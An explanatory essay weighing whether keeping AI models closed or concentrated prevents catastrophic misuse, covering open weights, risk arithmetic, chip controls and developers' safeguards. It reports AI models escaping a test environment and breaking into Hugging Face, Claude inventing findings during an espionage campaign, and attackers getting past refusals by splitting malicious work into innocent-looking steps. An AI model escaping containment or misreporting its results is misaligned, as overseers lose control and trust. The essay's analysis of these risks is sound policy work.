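# Does concentrating control of AI in companies or governments prevent catastrophic misuse?

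## What does it mean to concentrate or spread control of AI?

The dispute over control of artificial intelligence (AI) is about who may hold copies of a small number of highly capable systems. Most of these are language models, programs that write text and computer code, answer questions and carry out long tasks. Only a few organisations can afford to build the best ones. Some keep their models on their own servers and sell access, while others publish theirs for anyone to copy. Supporters of tight control argue that once anyone can copy and change a powerful model, someone will use it for mass harm. Opponents reply that the few companies or governments in control can fail or become a danger themselves, and that people defending against misuse need the best models too.

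### What holding the weights allows

During training, an algorithm works through vast amounts of text and adjusts billions or trillions of numbers until the model can predict what comes next. These numbers are the model's weights, which Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* compares to dials. They determine how an input, such as a question, becomes an output, and they hold much of what the model has learned. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it. Copying weights costs far less than making them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million and reported that the finished weights usually fitted into a file of less than 256 gigabytes.

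The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself. Customers use closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, through an app or by connecting their own software to the developer's service. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Z.ai's GLM, posts the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. Many people call such models "open source", but the researcher Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, keeps that term for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. In his lecture *Open Language Models* (2026), he also points out that many open-weight licences carry conditions. For example, companies that sell access to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass a $20 million threshold. Such conditions may bind businesses, but they do little to stop criminals.

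Every request to a closed model passes through machines that the developer controls, which gives the developer power over how people use the model. The developer can monitor requests and inspect any data that customers supply for fine-tuning (further training to change what a model does). It can refuse requests, either by training the model to decline them or by running a separate filter, and it can ban accounts. If someone finds a flaw, the developer can update the model for every user at once, or withdraw it if the flaw is bad enough.

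The developer loses nearly all of this after an open release. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that people can run the weights on their own computers, on rented cloud machines or through a specialist hosting company, and that by default the developer sees none of this use. Hosting companies know which models they run, so they could still do some monitoring. Users can also remove filters easily. Seger and colleagues report that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Developers can publish a corrected version, but a person who exploits the flaw has good reason to keep the old one, and nobody can recall the copies already made.

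Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare closed and open models in Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024). Microsoft quickly fixed a closed model after people used it to make nude images of the singer Taylor Swift. Offshoots of Stable Diffusion, an open model, went on producing sexual images of real people because no one could fix every copy. Still, a developer that can watch its users may misjudge their requests. For example, an attacker's request to search a program for security holes looks much like one from an engineer who wants to close them.

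### From open release to a single state project

Open and closed are the ends of a scale. Some developers let only approved people download the weights, and others practise staged release, giving a model to selected users first and to others later or never. For policy, the arrangements that matter most are these:

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can use the model | Who decides on access |
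|---|---|---|---|
| Open release to all | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone with the hardware or a hosting service | The developer, once; after release, nobody |
| Several competing closed developers | Each company holds its own | Customers who accept the terms | Each company separately |
| Closed developers under state licence or military contract | The company, sometimes with a state agency | Customers whom the rules allow; under a military contract, chiefly the armed forces | The company, within limits that the state sets |
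| A single state project | One state body | Whomever the government admits | Government officials |

A licence here means official permission that a company must obtain before it builds or releases a sufficiently capable model. Seger and colleagues listed licensing among the ways a government could enforce safety rules when the stakes are high. A 2024 essay from the think tank Chatham House objected that licensing could itself concentrate development among the major players, since they can best bear the burden. Under a military contract, the state becomes a customer and writes conditions into the deal. A single state project goes further and puts development itself under one government body. In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a troubling version in which China trains a model in secret and gives it only to its army and its security ministry.

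The table also shows that "concentrated" can mean that few organisations develop the models, that few people use them, or that few people have authority over them. ChatGPT has a very large number of users, but one company develops it and sets the rules for all of them. An open-weight model may also have one developer, with a budget few could match, but after release nobody, including the developer, has authority over every copy. Openness therefore spreads use and authority, but not necessarily development. Kapoor and colleagues expect it to do little to reduce concentration in the supply of computing power and specialised chips, the most concentrated part of the industry.

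Authority over an AI system can also be widely shared when few people use it. A state laboratory might admit only vetted scientists, while a legislature, a court and outside inspectors each had the power to stop its work. Some critics care most about who has this authority. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the entrepreneur Andy Konwinski writes of a decision that Anthropic had already reversed, "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." His argument does not depend on whether the decision was a bad one.

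### Misuse from below, misuse from above

Catastrophic misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause mass death, the failure of vital systems or an illegitimate seizure of power. Seger and colleagues cite a yardstick of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition excludes accidents. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under internal test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. According to Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, no OpenAI employee directed them. The break-in was therefore an accident rather than misuse, but it showed what such models can do and that a closed developer can lose control of its own system.

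The online textbook AI Safety Book divides misuse by where it starts. Bottom-up misuse comes from members of the public, including criminals and small groups, who gain access to a capable system. It becomes more likely as more people have access. Top-down misuse comes from the officials, companies or elites who control a system, and tight control makes it more likely. A policy that cuts the number of users therefore reduces the risk of bottom-up misuse but not top-down misuse, and it increases the risk of top-down misuse if it also concentrates authority.

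Judging whether a particular release is dangerous requires considering its marginal risk, which Kapoor and colleagues define as the harm that an open model adds beyond what closed models or older technology already make possible. For example, a new model that can list the properties of a dangerous virus adds almost no risk, because anyone can read the same facts on Wikipedia. A model that could help a novice through practical difficulties that no encyclopedia covers would add much more.

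Kapoor and colleagues' framework has six steps. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how large the risk already is, describes the existing defences, and looks for evidence of what the open model adds. The analyst then assesses how easily new defences could be built and states the assumptions plainly. When Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. They also applied the framework to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for faked sexual images, because open image models let people without any Photoshop skill produce such pictures of a chosen victim. The judgement about software flaws applied to the models of early 2024 and assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools.

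How much risk an open model adds depends on the baseline. It may add a lot compared with a web search, but little compared with a closed model that has weak safeguards. The baseline also moves, because once one capable model is out, the next of equal strength adds almost nothing by this measure, even if the two together have left the world more dangerous than it was. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh benefits against risks or capture dangers that nobody has thought of. They designed it for decisions to release models, but decisions to restrict them also require subtracting the top-down misuse a restriction makes possible from the bottom-up misuse it prevents.

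### How a capability leaves its custodian

A custodian is any company, contractor or state body that holds a capable AI system and decides who may use it. It can lose exclusive control of the system in several ways, but release is the only one it chooses.

Anyone who obtains a model's weights through theft, or through a leak by someone with legitimate access, gains all of the model's capabilities. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model only with researchers it approved case by case. A week later, the weights were on the open internet, according to Seger and colleagues.

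Through distillation, a rival can copy some of a closed model's abilities without obtaining its weights. The rival asks the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The technique is common and often legitimate, and developers use it on their own models. Amodei objects to distillation on an industrial scale. He argues that it needs far less computing power than training from scratch and lets Chinese developers come within months of the American frontier, though not overtake it.

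An ability can also spread through independent rediscovery, in which another team develops it on its own. Cheaper chips and better algorithms make this easier every year. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, the strongest language model of June 2020, cost at least $4.6 million, and that by September 2022 a team could in theory train an equally capable model for $450,000. A custodian can guard against theft with better security and against distillation by monitoring its customers, but neither measure stops a competitor with its own chips and researchers.

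### Who stands where in late 2026

Seger and colleagues made much of the case for caution in 2023. They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits in software and in most AI until then, but concluded that some models of the near future would be too risky to release, at least at first. They recommended staged release and supervised access for researchers as safer ways to get many of the same benefits. Narayanan and Kapoor disagreed a year later, finding very little evidence that open language models helped bad actors more than closed ones did. They thought the concentration of power in a few technology companies was perhaps the biggest danger.

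In July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and many others signed an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that no developer can control them after release. But they argued that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure", and that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' models. OpenAI and Google signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

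Amodei's answer was narrower than his critics had expected. He opposed a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he rejected the assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and he asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, pressed for more American open models. In October, he urged Britain not to rely on closed systems for critical work (Ingham, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns UK against relying on 'opaque' AI models*).

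*MIT Technology Review* contrasted the two men's views that same month in "Open models have real benefits. Do they outweigh the risks?", shortly after Anthropic had published a warning about GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises the article, also reports that Elizabeth Seger, lead author of the 2023 paper and now at the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. Someone can accept that argument and still think some models are too dangerous to release. Many experts want models to start closed and open up as evidence of their safety accumulates. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company that publishes open-weight models, supports this approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026).

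OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described the company as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The next day its president, Greg Brockman, told journalists that "having more models is a good thing" (Fortune, 2026).

Nearly everyone in the dispute has money at stake. Closed developers gain when regulators burden rivals that give their models away, and David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, accused them of wanting such regulation. Amodei granted that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this was his aim. Hugging Face runs a platform for sharing models, so its business depends on developers releasing them. Nvidia has an interest in open models because, as Lambert explains in *Open-source AI without Jensen*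 (2026), a few large customers that dominated AI could afford to design their own chips and cut into Nvidia's profits. He wrote the piece two days after Huang resigned in November 2026, and he expects much of Nvidia's funding for open models to end.

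## Why might fewer hands make a catastrophe less likely?

Supporters of tight control argue that some AI system may one day let a few people, or just one, kill on a huge scale or shut down vital services. In a large enough population, somebody will want to do that, and the threat of punishment will not stop everyone. Nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, so a single mistaken release is enough. They conclude that it is safest to keep the number of holders small, which is possible as long as the most capable systems depend on something scarce. This reasoning does not depend on who profits from tight control, and philosophers worked out much of it before language models could do anything dangerous.

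### A world in which destruction is easy

A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists in the 1930s had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass.

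Secrecy fails in this "easy nukes" story. The physicist who makes the discovery cannot persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them spreads the secret. If the government bans nuclear physics, students wonder what the danger is, and some of them work it out. Scientists abroad discover the method independently. Officials can try to confiscate glass and batteries, but these are everywhere. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under strict surveillance.

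Bostrom generalises the story into a hypothesis that, if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake, and people's motives vary widely. A few people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves. He finds it plausible that this group includes more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

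Changing the minds of people who would destroy civilisation, even at high cost to themselves, would not help much. Bostrom calls this group the "apocalyptic residual" and estimates that halving it would reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people or might let one person kill everybody, and in the second case one remaining member of the group would be enough. By the same reasoning, halving the number of people who can use a dangerous system would achieve little, so the argument favours limiting access to a handful of holders over slightly stricter checks on customers.

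Bostrom thinks the general remedy is preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an attack, and global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He describes an extreme version in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, software flags suspicious behaviour, and officers review the footage. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

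He also suggests narrower measures. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a synthesis machine. Closed AI models follow the same design. Restricting AI this way is far milder than watching everybody, but it works only while the dangerous ability depends on a model that few people can obtain. Bostrom sees some value even in temporary limits. While a new technology is still hard to use, screening the few people who can work with it may allow time for other defences.

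Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that his hypothesis is false. Not every danger he describes comes from too many people having access to a technology. In one of his scenarios, a few powerful states have weapons that give a strong advantage to whoever strikes first, and removing everyone else's access would not reduce their incentive to attack. He also warns that surveillance could help despots and that a world government could become a "single point of failure". His paper gives a reason to favour concentration, but how strong a reason depends on how likely such a technology is, and he gives no figure for that.

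### When one holder decides for everyone

Even a group of well-meaning people can cause a disaster if each of them can act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They believe that until the late 1970s only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had chosen to keep it secret. Then the staff of an American magazine, *The Progressive*, worked out the mechanism and published it because they thought secrecy was fuelling the Cold War. Bostrom and his colleagues think it is too soon to say whether that was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one in 1859, when he released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

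In one mathematical model, several people each estimate the value of an action, with some random error, and go ahead if their estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, each person has some probability p of mistaking it for a good idea, and the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the true harm is as large as the typical error, one person acting alone gets it wrong about 16% of the time. The chance that somebody acts rises to about 50% with four people and 58% with five. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or unusually careless, because one overly optimistic estimate is enough for the action to go ahead.

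The release of model weights fits this pattern. If five developers have equally capable models and four judge them too dangerous to publish, the fifth can still publish its own. National law may not solve the problem, because it can move the choice from companies to countries. Bostrom and his co-authors observe that the country that views an action most favourably is the most likely to allow it.

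But the curse is a better argument for making release decisions jointly than for leaving them to a few decision-makers or a single company or ministry. Under the same assumptions, a lone decision-maker still errs 16% of the time, while a majority vote among five people errs only about 3% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that decision-makers share evidence, allow for the possibility that they are the optimist, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists combine from different sources) until they had discussed its safety. Participants in a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following year.

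Joint control can also fail by making a group too cautious. If every member can block an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will reject too many good ideas. Bostrom and his co-authors give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. An AI regime that required every custodian to approve wider access might likewise deny useful models to hospitals or security engineers.

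One historical objection is that societies owe a great deal to people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more broadly. Bostrom and his co-authors reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including the public might well have favoured Ellsberg. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that people who know they are fallible will act more cautiously, so the curse is not inherent to collective action. That is true of the model, but AI developers also compete for customers and prestige, and a company that gains from publishing has less reason to correct for its own optimism.

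### The arithmetic of many hands

The same formula applies to deliberate misuse. If n holders act independently and each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A catastrophe here means one act of mass harm that a holder either commits or lets someone else commit. The figures below are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

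| Invented case | Chance that each holder fails in a year | Chance of at least one failure in a year | Expected failures a year | Years until a failure is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 custodians | 1% | 4.9% | 0.05 | 14 |
| 1,000 actors | 0.01% | 9.5% | 0.1 | 7 |
| 10,000 actors | 0.01% | 63% | 1 | 0.7 |

Each of the five custodians in this example is a hundred times as likely to fail as each outside actor, so their combined risk equals that of about 500 outsiders, which is still less than the risk from a thousand. Concentration therefore lowers the chance of a failure only if wide access would equip more than about 500 people who could carry out an attack. The number of downloads is a poor measure of how many such people there are, because most people who download a model have neither the means nor the wish to harm anyone.

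In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), the physician John Sotos estimated how long a civilisation would survive if many of its members could destroy it. He found that the median survival time is roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of people with that ability and the yearly probability that each one uses it. To apply this to future biotechnology, he counted about 180,000 people who had written at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) gives a median survival time of 3.8 years if each of them had a one-in-a-million chance per year of releasing a civilisation-ending plague.

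Sotos was imagining that somebody discovers a technique for ending civilisation that all those researchers could use. They cannot end civilisation today. He also counts only people who could both make a weapon and deliver it widely enough. For nuclear weapons he puts the number at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though bomb designs are comparatively well known. The count depends on a society's defences as well as on who has access, because better defences would reduce it.

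### Where the arithmetic can mislead

Most catastrophes would leave survivors, so the harm each failure does matters as well as the chance of having one. Sotos considers only the chance, on the assumption that the first failure ends everything. In the invented example, the expected number of failures a year is 0.05 for the five custodians, 0.1 for 1,000 outsiders and 1 for 10,000. The custodians are therefore as dangerous as 1,000 outsiders if a custodian's failure does twice as much harm as an outsider's, and as dangerous as 10,000 if it does 20 times as much. A factor of 20 is plausible, since a custodian may have vast computing power, models without safeguards and, if it is a state, an army it could use to seize or keep power.

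The formula also gives every holder in a group the same probability of failing, but real holders differ enormously. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* describes a case with 2,755 holders. If each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilisation, the median survival time is 251 years. If one of them instead has a 15% chance, the median falls to 4.2 years. Similarly, giving one of the five hypothetical custodians a 15% chance of failure raises the yearly risk from 4.9% to 18%, which is worse than the risk from 1,000 outsiders. A government can vet five organisations much more thoroughly than thousands of people, but it gains little by limiting control to five if one of them is reckless.

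The risk also depends on how skilled the actors are. *Who Should We Fear More*, a paper on biological risk, models an attack as a chain of steps and assumes that powerful actors are rare but more likely to succeed at each one. In that model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor, although weak ones are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, however, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a state laboratory has a 90% chance of completing each step and an amateur has a 30% chance. The laboratory is about 59,000 times as likely to succeed in a ten-step plot, but only 27 times as likely in a three-step plot. The case for restricting an AI model is therefore much stronger if the model removes whole steps from an attack than if it makes each step a little quicker.

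Failures may not be independent either. If the five custodians all rely on the same flawed security software, one attacker could break into all of them in the same week. The chance of at least one failure in a year would then be nearer 1% than 4.9%, but a year with any failure would have five. Outsiders' failures can cluster as well, because thousands of people may download the same modified model and one successful attack may inspire others. For both groups, the simple formula overstates how often failures occur and understates how severe they can be when they do.

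A more serious problem is that the table presents custodians and outsiders as alternatives, when open release adds outsiders to the custodians. A developer that publishes its weights still has its staff, its data centres and perhaps a stronger unreleased model. With five custodians, the chance of at least one failure is 14% if there are 1,000 outsiders and 65% if there are 10,000.

This weakens a common argument for openness. Suppose that custodians' failures are 20 times as harmful as outsiders' failures. The custodians then account for as much expected harm each year as one outsider's attack, and that harm remains after the release unless the release itself changes it. A thousand outsiders add a tenth to that harm. Openness reduces the total only if it makes the custodians more than a tenth less dangerous, perhaps by giving other people the means to resist them, or if it strengthens everyone's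 defences by a similar amount. With 10,000 outsiders, openness would have to remove the entire danger from custodians just to break even. Someone who favours open release therefore has to show that it makes custodians less dangerous or society more resilient, not just that custodians are dangerous.

### Treating chips like uranium

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose that states cooperate to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. Rivals such as the United States and China would work together on this, much as the nuclear powers try to keep bomb material away from the same groups.

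The plan treats advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Companies would need a licence to sell them and would have to report who received them and where they went next. Inspectors would visit data centres, and tamper-evident cameras would confirm that the declared chips were still there. The chips could also estimate their position from signal delays and shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. The plan focuses on chips because they are physical objects that few companies can make, and computing power largely determines how capable a model is.

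They would also try to protect the weights from well-resourced terrorists and from insiders who want to leak a model on principle, but not from a rival superpower's best spies, because keeping them out would take years and drive away foreign researchers. They think publishing the weights could be far worse than theft by a rival state, since anyone could then use the model indefinitely. They therefore want an international ban on releasing the weights of models that match expert virologists.

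Hendrycks and colleagues would let AI technology spread widely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and they consider the matter debatable if it favours attackers but can do only local damage. They would strictly limit only technology that favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put engineered diseases in this category because cures take much longer to develop than a virus takes to spread. They also include attacks on power and water systems, because operators often leave old software unpatched for years. Web browsers are easier to defend because they get frequent updates. Critics who favour resilience dispute how far attackers would keep their advantage.

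The best-known objection to the nuclear analogy is that people can copy weights but not uranium. Someone who steals enough uranium for one bomb can build only that bomb, and the owner can see that the material is missing, whereas someone who copies a model leaves the original in place and can give it to a million people. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) also points out that nuclear material has measurable signatures and that inspectors can detect the tiniest traces. A stolen file on a private computer has no such signature.

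Because model weights can be copied, concentration is both more important and harder to maintain. Copying is the reason Hendrycks and his co-authors want to stop a dangerous model from being published, and they compare leaked weights to a published recipe for a bioweapon rather than to stolen uranium. But it also means that one leak can increase the number of custodians from five to thousands. If each of five custodians had a 2% chance of leaking its weights each year (another invented figure), the chance of at least one leak within ten years would be 64%.

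The comparison between chips and uranium holds up better, though not completely. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) accepts that both technologies need scarce physical inputs and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. But it argues that the important similarities end there, because AI has no sharp division between civil and military programmes. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) denies that chips are scarce enough for the comparison to hold. Smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a task requires. The article concludes that export controls can delay the spread of a technology but cannot prevent it. Chip controls are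 also better at stopping people from training a leading model than from running a published one, which takes far less computing power.

Controls may have done less to limit the spread of nuclear weapons than the analogy with AI suggests. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, mainly because most countries weighed the advantages and disadvantages and decided not to build them, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. Few countries or companies will decide against capable AI, because it helps them write software and run businesses as well as fight wars. An AI nonproliferation regime would have to hold back far more people who want the technology, with less control over what they need to build it.

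Even if such a regime worked, Hendrycks and his co-authors would not want it to leave only one holder. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They argue that China would see the data centre from space and sabotage or attack it rather than wait for the United States to gain a permanent advantage. They prefer several rival powers that can each disable the others' most threatening projects. By their reasoning, cutting the number of holders from thousands to a few makes terrorism less likely, but going further and leaving only one would raise the risk of war.

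## How much misuse can a developer stop while it keeps a model closed?

Keeping a model closed reduces bottom-up misuse only if the developer can turn away customers who mean harm and stop outsiders from copying the model's capabilities. Much of the detailed public evidence on both comes from Anthropic's accounts of its own service. Anthropic has an interest in showing both that its defences work and that the threat is serious enough to justify regulation.

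### From refusal to withdrawal

Training a model to decline harmful requests stops people who openly ask for something like ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay). But the model receives only what the user writes, so it cannot check who the user is. The user may also send it just one harmless-looking step of a larger task whose purpose would be obvious from the whole.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic trained the ones for Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, to recognise four kinds of cybersecurity request. They are meant to always block requests for malware, sabotage of power or water systems, and other tasks that help attackers far more than defenders, and to allow routine work, such as fixing known flaws, and most low-risk research. The hardest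 kind to judge is work that security professionals do every day but would be a crime without permission, such as breaking into a client's network to test it. Anthropic explained that the difference depends on who is doing the work and under what authority. A classifier cannot reliably tell, so Fable 5 is meant to refuse such work to everyone for now.

Anthropic also makes the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this buffer a "safety margin". Someone who gets past the classifiers will often unlock only something in the buffer. But the buffer also blocks honest users' requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" and getting a weaker model instead.

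Before the release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported at the launch that they found none, although the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards one in a brief early trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out jailbreaks and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. A state agency or a large criminal market could spend far more than 1,000 hours looking for one.

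When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. In early data this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. False alarms annoy users less when they still get a decent answer, so the developer can use stricter classifiers. The arrangement fails if the weaker model is good enough to do harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one distillation case, all of them used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Fable's stricter safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable was on general sale for only about two of those nine months, and Mythos never was.

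Identity checks work against people who cannot or will not prove who they are. Anthropic can demand proof when it sees signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. But a check only identifies the person who opened the account, and someone else may be using it. Attackers increasingly steal API keys, the codes that connect a customer's software to the model, so the customer is billed and suspected for what the attackers do. Even when Anthropic knows who a user is, it may not know whether their work is dangerous. Some of the people it banned in 2026 were working scientists who had used Claude from unsupported regions for research on dangerous viruses and toxins, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

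Bans remove users the developer has already caught. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of its bans in that period. A determined user can return with a new account. In May 2026, Anthropic banned all the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude, and the operator returned within days.

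A developer can also withdraw a model from everybody. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after releasing it, because a US government order barred foreign nationals from using it and the company could not check nationality in real time. It restored the service on 1 July. Withdrawal cuts off honest users too, and the developer cannot take back code or advice the model has already given. It also achieves little if other models can do the same things. The order followed a report that Fable 5 had identified software flaws despite its safeguards, and Anthropic found that several less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws.

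### A million false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor will flag mostly innocent people if malicious users are rare enough. In an invented example, a closed model has a billion users, and 1,000 of them want to do serious harm. A monitor catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the innocent ones. It finds 900 malicious users but also flags about a million innocent people, so only about one flagged user in 1,100 is malicious. If an employee spent ten minutes on each case, the review would keep about 93 people busy for a year.

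Even catching every malicious user would barely change this, because it would add only 100 real cases to a million false alarms. Checking flagged users again or screening a smaller group helps far more. In the table below, the second check is independent of the first, catches 90% of the malicious users it examines and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. In the last row, the developer offers a dangerous function only to 100,000 vetted people, including 50 malicious users the vetting missed, and screens them with the original monitor.

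| Invented case | Malicious users caught | Malicious users missed | Innocent users flagged | Share of flagged users who are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor, a billion users | 900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| A second check on everyone flagged | 810 | 190 | 10,000 | 1 in 13 |
| One monitor, 100,000 vetted users | 45 | 5 | 100 | 1 in 3 |

The second check spares 99% of the innocent people but lets 90 more malicious users through. With vetting, only five undetected malicious users have access to the dangerous function. The other 950 can still use the rest of the model, so the benefit of vetting depends on how well the developer can separate dangerous abilities from ordinary ones.

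Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, only to selected organisations that protect important software. It also concluded that it could safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to users it had reason to trust, because information that helps someone weaken a virus may also help someone strengthen it.

The example leaves out the information that builds up over time. A developer that keeps records can combine many weak signals, and may spot misuse in a month of requests that each look innocent. Anthropic now stores all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, partly to find attacks that spread across many requests. Customers lose some privacy as a result. The virologists' platform had used a service that kept no data, which hid what its users were asking.

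### What monitoring has caught

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group that was using Claude to break into organisations' computers. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, among them technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including looking for weaknesses, testing stolen passwords and sorting through the data it found. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes on it.

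Claude also hindered the operation by exaggerating its findings and sometimes inventing them, so the attackers had to check its results. For example, it reported passwords that did not work.

Refusal training failed in this case because Claude carried out tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. Monitoring detected the group from its sustained activity, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the operation, banned accounts, warned victims and worked with the authorities. It did not publish when the operation began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked undetected. If the group had run an open-weight model, no developer could have warned the victims.

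The cases from 2026 are similar in that Anthropic stopped each operation, often after it had done serious damage. A group with apparent links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and stole over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. A lone French-speaking activist used only stolen keys to attack European political parties and media for a month, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for roughly three weeks to attack others.

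These cases show that skilled attackers could work for weeks on a closed service, and that Anthropic could still reconstruct their methods and warn others. We can't use them to estimate what share of misuse Anthropic catches, because the company chose them for being unusual and nobody has counted the operations it missed.

Closed models may also deter people from attempting attacks. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers on a closed service work in a "panopticon", a prison in which a guard can see every cell. Even if they get an account and the model cooperates, the developer keeps logs that could later expose their methods and targets. Saxe thinks this risk helped keep attackers from fully using AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. He was writing soon after the release of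 GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that attackers could run in private. He considered it nearly as good as the best closed models at such tasks.

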